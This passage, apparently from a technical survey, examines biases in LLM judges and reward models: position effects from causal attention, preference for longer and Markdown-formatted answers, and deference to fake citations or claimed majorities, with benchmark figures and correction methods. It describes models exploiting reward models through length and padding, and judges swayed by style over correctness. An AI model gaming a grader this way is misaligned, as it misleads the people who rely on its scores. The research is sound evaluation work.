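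A judge with little overall preference for either position can still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation judging, Mistral-Large chose each position almost equally often when it compared style (49.3% and 49.5%), but 29% of its verdicts changed after a swap. Yagubyan found no significant overall preference in GPT-4.1-mini, although order had a significant effect on 24 of 29 individual questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that decide legal disputes. Three models favoured the party that argued first and five the party that argued second, but reversing the order changed individual outcomes by more than these preferences could explain.

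An evaluator also can't assume that a position bias measured on one task will hold on another. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these cases and the first in both orders in one. Norman and colleagues had measured a position bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench.

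### How order gets into a verdict

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. Later work gives some support to both ideas.

Each layer of a transformer updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. Language models normally use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This gives early tokens more influence with each layer. Suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each of the three. By then half of the second token's content has come from the first, so after two layers the last token gets 61% of its content from the first token, 28%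 from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers the first token's share is 79%.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a network with causal attention alone, the share of each token's content that comes from the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The share that comes from any later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t after t layers, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

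Position encoding, which gives the model the relative positions of tokens, has the opposite effect, because the common methods weaken attention to distant tokens. In one simple method, attention falls off exponentially at a rate m per token. Wu and colleagues showed that a token in a network of t layers is then influenced most by content about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens for 10 layers and 190 for 20, so adding layers again shifts influence towards the start.

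In practice, the first token doesn't dominate. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature that the earlier proof left out. Each layer adds its output to what the token already contains, so the token keeps some of its own content. In their analysis, the competing effects often give the most influence to the two ends of a text and the least to the middle. Even with unlimited layers, the first token dominates only under certain conditions.

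Wu and colleagues varied the training data of small networks that had to find which of eight labelled items matched a final query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks still did better on early items. When the match was always at one end or the other, networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends. A network can therefore learn a position preference from skewed data, though the experiment doesn't show that any actual judge's training data is skewed this way.

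Other researchers intervened in full-sized models. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that changing the causal mask in early layers altered how later layers spread their attention across positions. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that order can affect a transformer only through causal attention and position encoding, because the other parts treat a token the same way at every position. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other in both directions and assigns them new positions based on attention weights. They proved that the model's output then can't depend on the answers' order.

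On a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3 70B without PINE was right 87.8% of the time when the correct answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order. The researchers report a gain of 8.7 points over a shuffled order, but their shuffled score of 78.9% is oddly lower than the score for either fixed order. The gain over the average of the two fixed orders is between 3 and 4 points.

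None of this predicts which position a judge will favour. If the first answer has more influence on the computation, both its merits and its faults may count for more. In the same experiments, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model scored 29.5% when the correct answer came first and 76.6% when it came second, whereas the 110-billion-parameter version scored 87.2% and 75.7%. This is roughly what we would expect if depth favours early text, but the larger model also differs in ability. Architecture alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second answer on one benchmark and neither answer on another.

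### A bad rule or a default

A position preference would count as a good rule misapplied only if it relied on a cue that usually goes with quality. Evaluators assign the order of answers arbitrarily, so position doesn't indicate quality in judging. A model might have learned the preference from text where order does matter, such as search results listed best first, but the experiments above don't test this.

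Reason's account includes two better candidate explanations. The judge may have a bad rule, such as "choose the first answer", or it may default to position when the answers give it too little basis for choosing, which would be a case of underspecification. A bad rule should affect both easy and close comparisons, while a default should mainly affect close ones.

Most of the evidence suggests that judges use position as a default when neither answer is clearly better. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 98.8% of pairs, but in only 67.5% when GPT-3.5 was compared with Claude-v1, which was close to it in quality. GPT-4 was also far more consistent on mathematics and coding (86% each) than on the humanities (36%). In related work on multiple-choice tests, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT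 Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on a law school admission test left the accuracy of leading models essentially unchanged.

Shi and colleagues also found that consistency rises with the gap in quality, but this result follows partly from how they measured the gap. They calculated it from the judge's own verdicts and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the measured gap can't exceed 0.3 on a scale that ends at 0.5, however different the answers are. The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem because people already knew that LLaMA-13B was the weaker model.

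Whether a comparison is close depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues found that many judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. These two were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, so its pairs were presumably easier for them to tell apart.

Weak judges' errors are harder to classify. When Vicuna-13B was compared with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, swapping the order of the answers changed 5% of GPT-4's results and 52.5% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT may have been following something like a bad rule, or it may have been unable to detect a difference that GPT-4 detected easily.

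### Correcting for order

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 pairs. It picks X in both orders on 50 pairs, Y in both orders on 20, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30. X wins 80 comparisons if its answers always come first and 50 if they always come second.

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order for each pair. The 30 order-dependent pairs then split about evenly, and X wins about 65 times, give or take two or three. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for rankings of five answers, after finding that an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, when it should have been 20%. Randomising makes the totals fair but leaves the 30 verdicts to chance, which is a problem for anyone who uses the verdicts individually, for example to choose training data.

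Evaluators can instead have the judge score both answers in each order and average the scores. If X gets 8 in first place and 6 in second, while Y gets 8 in first place and 7 in second, each answer wins when it comes first. The averages are 7 for X and 7.5 for Y, so Y wins. Using both orders doubles the number of calls, and averaging cancels the bias only if coming first helps both answers equally.

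Judging in both orders also leaves other errors in place. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT and Vicuna, six GPT-4 judgments in a single order matched the human majority 60.9% of the time. Three judgments in each order, at the same cost, raised this to 62.5%, a gain of about one question in 80. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7%.

Zheng and colleagues used the more cautious method of declaring a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders and calling everything else a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) follows the same rule, so its 500 comparisons took 1,000 calls. In the example above, X gets 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, X's score is again 65, but it no longer depends on a random choice of order.

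This method loses information, because a tie can now mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge couldn't tell which was better. In *WARP* (2026), which used this method, three judges had tie rates between 46% and 71%. If X's answers were better on most of the tied pairs, a score of 65 understates its lead.

A judge can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. The small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same. On pairs designed to mislead judges, swapping the order has even lowered accuracy.

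Some other fixes have limits too. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it shifted GPT-3.5's preference from the first position to the second. PINE roughly doubles the running time and requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial judges. Developers can also reward consistent verdicts during training, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

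Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that graded a single text against a rubric, and found that their scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores.

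## Preferring longer and better-formatted answers

Unlike its position in the prompt, an answer's length is often related to its quality. A longer answer tends to cover more of the question, and headings and lists can make a technical explanation easier to follow. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, which record which of two answers was preferred. A judge that favours length is therefore using a rule that is right more often than not. It misapplies the rule when an answer is long because of padding, or well formatted but irrelevant, which makes length the clearest case of a good rule misapplied among the cues that sway LLM judges.

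Two methods that weakened the link between length and score also lowered agreement with human preferences, according to tests cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. People may sometimes favour length for poor reasons too, so their choices aren't an exact measure of how good the rule of preferring longer answers is.

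### How preference data teaches the rule

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. They train the reward model on pairs of answers in which one was chosen over the other, so that it tends to score the chosen answer higher. It can therefore learn to favor any feature that is more common in chosen answers. The general-purpose models that later serve as judges have usually been trained with such reward models, so they probably pick up some of the same preferences.

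A reward model can turn a mild tendency in its training data into a strict rule. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and the model can detect no other difference between the answers. The best fit scores the longer answer ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. That gap is modest, but anyone who picks the higher-scoring answer will get the longer one every time.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of how strongly reward models favor longer answers. The correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for a reward model trained on human choices between answers to general questions, 0.55 for one trained on upvotes on technical forums, and 0.67 for one trained on synthetic preferences about dialogues. When a language model was trained against the first of these, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain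 in reward remained, compared with about half on the forum data.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% when trained with the real reward model. LLM judges decided these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons.

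Balancing the same dataset by length removed the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports weaker positive rank correlations between length and reward, from 0.27 to 0.37, in reward models before correction.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data behind four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

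To test whether models overuse these cues, the researchers rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as they could. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. On average, the added features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people mildly disliked what the reward model favoured. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

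Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly preferred the structured version, but so did people, and their choices differed on only about 13% of pairs. As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an unwanted feature added. This reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% across all features, but increased it from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists because it weakened a preference that was already about right.

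### Tests made of exceptions

On ordinary pairs of answers, a judge that favors the longer one often chooses the same answer as a judge that evaluates content. Researchers therefore build pairs on which the two would disagree.

LLMBar, the benchmark used in the audit of eight judges, is one such test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed 319 of its 419 pairs to mislead the judge. For the largest group, they matched each instruction with a similar one, then paired a weak model's answer to the original with a stronger source's answer to the similar one. For example, if the instruction asks for a list of French rivers, the judge might see a plain list beside an elegant essay on the Seine. They discarded any candidate pair that a panel of ChatGPT judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.

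Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of these misleading pairs. GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the benchmark's 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 80.8% when the prompt included a few general rules, such as prioritizing whether an answer "honestly executes the instruction". In Reason's terms, the mismatch between answer and instruction is a countersign, and the added rule is an instruction to look for it. Having GPT-4 also write its own criteria and a reference answer raised accuracy to 82.8%.

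The misleading pairs are still hard for smaller models. In *VERA* (2026), models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that were trained as judges scored 65.0% and 70.2% on them, both lower than GPT-4 scored with the simplest prompt in 2023.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness more systematically. For each prompt, it includes a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold text). Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

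| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer is detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A judge that ignored style would score about the same at all three levels. In 2024 the reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It could often tell right from wrong on Normal, where style gave no help, so its failure on Hard wasn't simply a lack of knowledge. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests that it favoured plainer answers.

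A reward model can score a longer wrong answer above a correct one. In an example from the paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

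Scores have improved since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human checks and LLM judges to select 26 million preference pairs for its models. Wang and colleagues describe these models as state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on this test. Reward models that write out their reasoning have also improved, and one in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) scores 76.1% on Hard and 85.0% on average.

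A reward model can score higher on Hard by relying less on style, without getting better at judging content. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance at each level, then reweighted the pairs to make the model less sensitive to style. Its score rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy and from 70.6% to 69.1% on Normal.

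The reweighted model is the better judge only when the worse-styled answer is correct in about half or more of the pairs that differ in style. At half, the original and reweighted models are almost equally accurate, at about 65%. If the better-styled answer is correct in 60% of these pairs, the original scores 0.6 × 87.6 + 0.4 × 42.4 ≈ 69.5%, and the reweighted model scores 66.8%. The worse-styled answer is likely to be correct often enough to favor the reweighted model when other models are being trained to exploit the judge's preferences.

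The mix of answer pairs in a test can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. Accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but fell to just above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

### Correcting scores for length

Length can have a large effect on rankings. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. In six-turn conversations, the difference was 3.00 places. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since longer medical answers can be more complete.

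Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a way to correct for length after the judging is done. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and averages the judge's probability of preferring the model. Their correction estimates what this win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. It first fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

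P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 100 words matter less when the gap is already large. The last term accounts for how a model may do better on some instructions than others, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

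The corrected win rate drops the length term and averages the rest over all instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.4), the length coefficient φ is 1.2, and the model's answer to an instruction of zero difficulty is longer by one standard deviation. The judge's expected preference for the model's answer is logistic(−0.4 + 1.2 × 0.76), or about 63%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or about 40%.

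Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. Depending on this instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places.

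The length correction adjusts a model's overall score but leaves individual verdicts unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who uses those verdicts as training data. It also removes any credit that a longer answer earned by being more complete. And it doesn't fully prevent manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length it was told to write.

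### Five judges on padded and truncated answers

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik tested whether judges can tell useful length from padding. The experiments ran between April and June 2025 with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add no facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share on which it picked the shorter one. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer answer was more complete. A separate test compared Markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content, in both orders.

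| Judge | Length bias on padded pairs | Same, with step-by-step reasoning | Complete answer preferred to truncated one | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.88 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 1.00 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.96 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 1.00 | +0.68 |

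All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. They differed when the extra text was padding. Llama and the two Gemini models still favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. (One sentence in the paper says that every model preferred brevity, but its own results contradict this.)

The samples are small. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer on only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance, while Llama's +0.44 is a difference of 22 pairs. Also, 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik scored these by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer answer.

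The preference for Markdown was stronger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama. To check whether human readers share the preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown answer 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and four other judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer, and these two agreed on only about half of the pairs.

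The preference also varied by subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Markdown version of every mathematics answer, but for creative writing Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. This is consistent with a rule that has some basis, because headings and lists are more useful in a worked solution than in a story.

Soumik also compared ways of reducing bias, using 200 pairs from LLMBar and 400 from MT-Bench. On LLMBar, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, but only Claude's gain, from 74.0% to 87.0%, was statistically significant. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs, because its explanations often focused on the superficial strengths of the worse answer.

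Judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 6.5 points for Llama, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.1 for GPT-4o. The losses for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash were smaller and not significant. Much of the loss comes from the scoring rule, which counted disagreements between the two orders as ties. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so every tie was an error. If each tie earned half a mark, most of the loss should disappear.

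On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, the same rule did no harm. The best strategy there combined judging in both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's agreement was the highest of any configuration in the main comparison, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost. The strategy made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

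No strategy reduced length bias in all five judges. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude much better at rejecting polished answers that missed the instruction, but it also made Claude and GPT-4o favor the longer answer more in padded pairs. Checking whether an answer follows the instruction and discounting padding therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a prompt that improves one may not improve the other.

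### Why there is no universal verbosity bias

LLM judges prefer longer answers on average, but not every judge does. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measured how much more each judge favoured longer answers than people did. The gap averaged 4.7 points, but ranged from +11.3 for GPT-4o-mini and +9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B to about −2 for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

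The evidence also doesn't justify replacing the universal claim with one about model families. Soumik tested only one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4o was neutral in that study, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini had the strongest length preference in *PRIMEAPE*. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step changed its bias score by 0.30, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash under the plain prompt.

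The ranking also differs among later models. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) removed both the question and the image from a judging prompt, leaving a fluent answer with nothing to check it against. A sound judge should lower its score sharply. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the maximum possible and Claude Opus 4.5's by 92%, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%. Although this tests fluency rather than length, OpenAI's model did worst of the three, while its predecessor had been among the least swayed by padding.

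An evaluator therefore has to measure length bias in the judge, prompt and language they plan to use, testing both pairs in which the longer answer is merely padded and pairs in which it is better. A fixed length penalty that works for Llama 3.3 70B could make a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 prefer incomplete answers to complete ones.

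## Deferring to authority and majority opinion

Authority bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes with a citation, a title or an expert's name. Bandwagon bias is the tendency to favour an answer because other people reportedly prefer it. Unlike an answer's position, both cues can be evidence of quality. Someone who cites a source may well have read it, and an answer that many people independently prefer is more likely to be good.

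How much a judge should rely on a cue depends on its other evidence. Suppose that when only one of two answers has a citation, that answer is correct 75% of the time. A judge with no other evidence should pick the cited answer. But if the judge has checked both answers and assigned a 95% probability to the uncited one being correct, the citation should lower that probability only to about 86% (from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 19 to 3). The judge should still pick the uncited answer, and it misapplies the rule if it lets the citation decide.

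There are two main countersigns. One is a sign that the source is fabricated, or that nobody can say who was in the majority. The other is that the judge can check the claim without relying on the source. For example, a textbook reference adds nothing to the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, because anyone can compare the two numbers.

### The CALM catalogue

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes authority and majority opinion in CALM, a catalogue of twelve biases with automated tests. The other ten involve position, length, famous model names, irrelevant details, faulty reasoning, emotional tone, the author's social identity, step-by-step reasoning, the judge's own answers, and the knowledge that an answer has been revised. The paper cites an earlier study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that fabricated citations could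 make LLM judges less accurate.

In the authority test, a language model invented a book reference, web address or quotation, and the program attached it to one of two answers. In the bandwagon test, the program added a sentence to the prompt claiming, for example, that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Each test used 150 pairs of answers and six judges. The researchers also ran the unchanged prompts twice to measure how often the judges' choices varied without any edit.

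The two cues affected different judges. Claude 3.5 had a robustness rate of 86.5% for fake citations, not far below its repeat baseline of 91.5%, but only 61.0% for claimed majorities, the lowest of the six. ChatGPT did badly on both, with 66.2% for fake citations and 68.8% for claimed majorities against a baseline of 90.6%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 84.6% for fake citations was close to its baseline of 85.6%, so most of the changes in its judgments could be noise. Web addresses had less effect than books or quotations, and the size of the claimed majority made little difference.

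In the example verdicts that Ye and colleagues examined, the judge gave the citation as a reason for its choice. Yet when they asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in a judging prompt, each identified the authority cue in 84% of cases and the majority claim in at least 92%. Judges can often recognise these cues when asked, but they may not discount them while judging.

A robustness rate measures how often verdicts change, but not whether the judge moved towards the cited answer or away from it. A later study found that most of the citations in the released data appear to belong to other questions.

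### The same tests in October 2026

In that later study, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran nine of CALM's tests on two LLM judges from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. They generated new citations that matched the answers, and put each one on the better answer as well as the worse one. The claimed majority always favoured the worse answer. To separate the effect of a cue from noise, they subtracted the robustness rate from the repeat baseline and called the difference the excess.

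The table's middle three columns show how often each LLM judge picked the answer labeled better in the original datasets. The last column shows the excess verdict changes per 100 for claimed majorities.

| Judge | Accuracy, no citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Excess for majority claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 3 |
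| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 3 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the answer with the citation. All the other models avoided it, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasoned briefly before answering. They therefore looked very accurate when the citation was on the worse answer and very inaccurate when it was on the better one. On a benchmark that put citations only on worse answers, as CALM's examples do, this aversion would have looked like good judgment.

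This study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was also one of CALM's judges. It may therefore have been avoiding some of the citations in 2024 too, but CALM's robustness rates couldn't have shown it.

The newer judges may not be wrong to avoid answers with citations, because all the citations were fake and some were absurd. One answer, which said that a young bird finally leaves its nest, used a quotation from Nelson Mandela as support. A fabricated source misleads the reader, so the better of two answers may no longer be better once one is added. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are making a mistake. If the judges also avoid answers with genuine sources, they are still applying a crude rule, though a different one from before.

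Majority claims had little effect on the 2026 LLM judges. None met the study's criterion for bias, which requires the whole 95% interval of the excess to lie above 5 verdicts per 100. In one test, a user asked an AI assistant how far the assistant was from Paris. The better answer explained that an AI has no physical location. The prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred an answer saying "I am not sure". Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer and wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy. CALM's judging prompt warns against being swayed by order, length and names but doesn't mention popularity, so the model wasn't just following an instruction.

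Five of the eight typed decision models met the criterion on majority claims. Perplexity Decider and Clef had excesses of 26 and 27, although both are based on Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of only 6 as an ordinary judge. The cause could be the extra training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation or the way the verdict is read from the model, and the study can't separate these. The decision models' median robustness rate also fell from 87% when the claimed majority was 60% to 80% when it was 90%.

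In most of the tests, including the one with majority claims, cues mainly changed uncertain verdicts. They changed 30% of verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. We would expect this if the models use popularity as a default when they can't tell which answer is better. But citations on the better answer overturned confident verdicts as well.

Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone had a larger effect than either cue, reducing the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges from 97% to 30%, though some of these rewrites may also have made the answer less clear. Position had little effect on these judges, with an excess of at most 6, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

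### What the cues do inside a judge

Lukassen and colleagues compared pairs of answers, while Xu and colleagues had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues used 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and tested seven kinds of cue, each in a plus and a minus version. Their work on internal shifts is also relevant to whether judges follow rules at all.

A plus cue is meant to make the answer look better and a minus cue to make it look worse, whatever effect the cue actually has on the score. The plus version of the authority cue adds an invented academic reference. The minus version inserts "citation needed" markers and a note that no source supports the claims, so it tests how the judge treats missing support rather than an authority. The bandwagon cue is a note giving the share of earlier reviewers who rated the answer highly, such as 96% in a plus version and 19% in a minus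 version.

The table shows how each cue changed the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which was 5.84 without any cue.

| Cue | Plus version | Minus version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion (bandwagon) | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citation or lack of one (authority) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim of careful revision, or of none | +0.77 | −0.57 |
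| Name of a strong or weak model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Bad reviews lowered the score more than any other cue, but good reviews also lowered it, on all nine benchmarks. A note claiming careful revision raised the score, so the judge wasn't simply penalizing every answer with a note attached. The judge may treat unexplained praise as an attempt to influence the verdict, but the experiment doesn't test this.

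The effects also varied by benchmark. Bad reviews lowered scores by between 1.03 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Missing citations showed nearly the opposite pattern, lowering scores by 1.25 points on PubMedQA and 0.42 on CommonsenseQA. This seems partly sensible, since a medical claim needs a source more than an everyday one, such as that moss grows in forests. But missing citations also lowered scores by 1.05 points on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, where sources seem less relevant.

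Xu and colleagues estimated each cue's internal shift from cases in which the score had moved by at least two points. Adding the shift to inputs without the cue moved scores by about 3.4 points for the bad-review cue and 1.6 for missing citations, roughly twice as much as writing the cue into the text. Subtracting it from inputs that contained the cue removed about 60% of the distortion for both cues. However, adding the bad-review shift also changed the ranking of answers considerably, and the new scores had a correlation of only 0.58 with the original ones.

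The same directions can help predict distorted scores in advance. A simple predictor based on them identified which answers would lose at least a point with an AUC of 0.82 on three unseen benchmarks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Both the predictor and the interventions need access to the judge's internals.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people reacted to the notes. Three annotators compared 250 pairs for each of four cues, including these two, and rated the versions with and without the cue as almost exactly equal. But they saw the two versions side by side, so they could tell the answer hadn't changed. The judge was given one version at a time, and the judging prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question. A judge given only "the answer is (B)" has little to check, so relying on earlier reviewers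 is more reasonable.

### When deference is an error

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news articles, counts an appeal to authority as a trigger only when the credential replaces evidence. This would include a leading nutrition expert's warning that a formula is "potentially devastating", but not the same expert's report of a 12% rise in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people, because readers can assess that finding.

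Judges often lack that evidence. Someone asking about a drug interaction may get two fluent answers, one of which cites a clinical guideline. If the judge can't look up the guideline and hasn't learned the pharmacology, favouring the cited answer is probably its best option. Favouring that answer for its citation would be wrong if the judge could tell that the guideline didn't exist, or could work out the answer itself.

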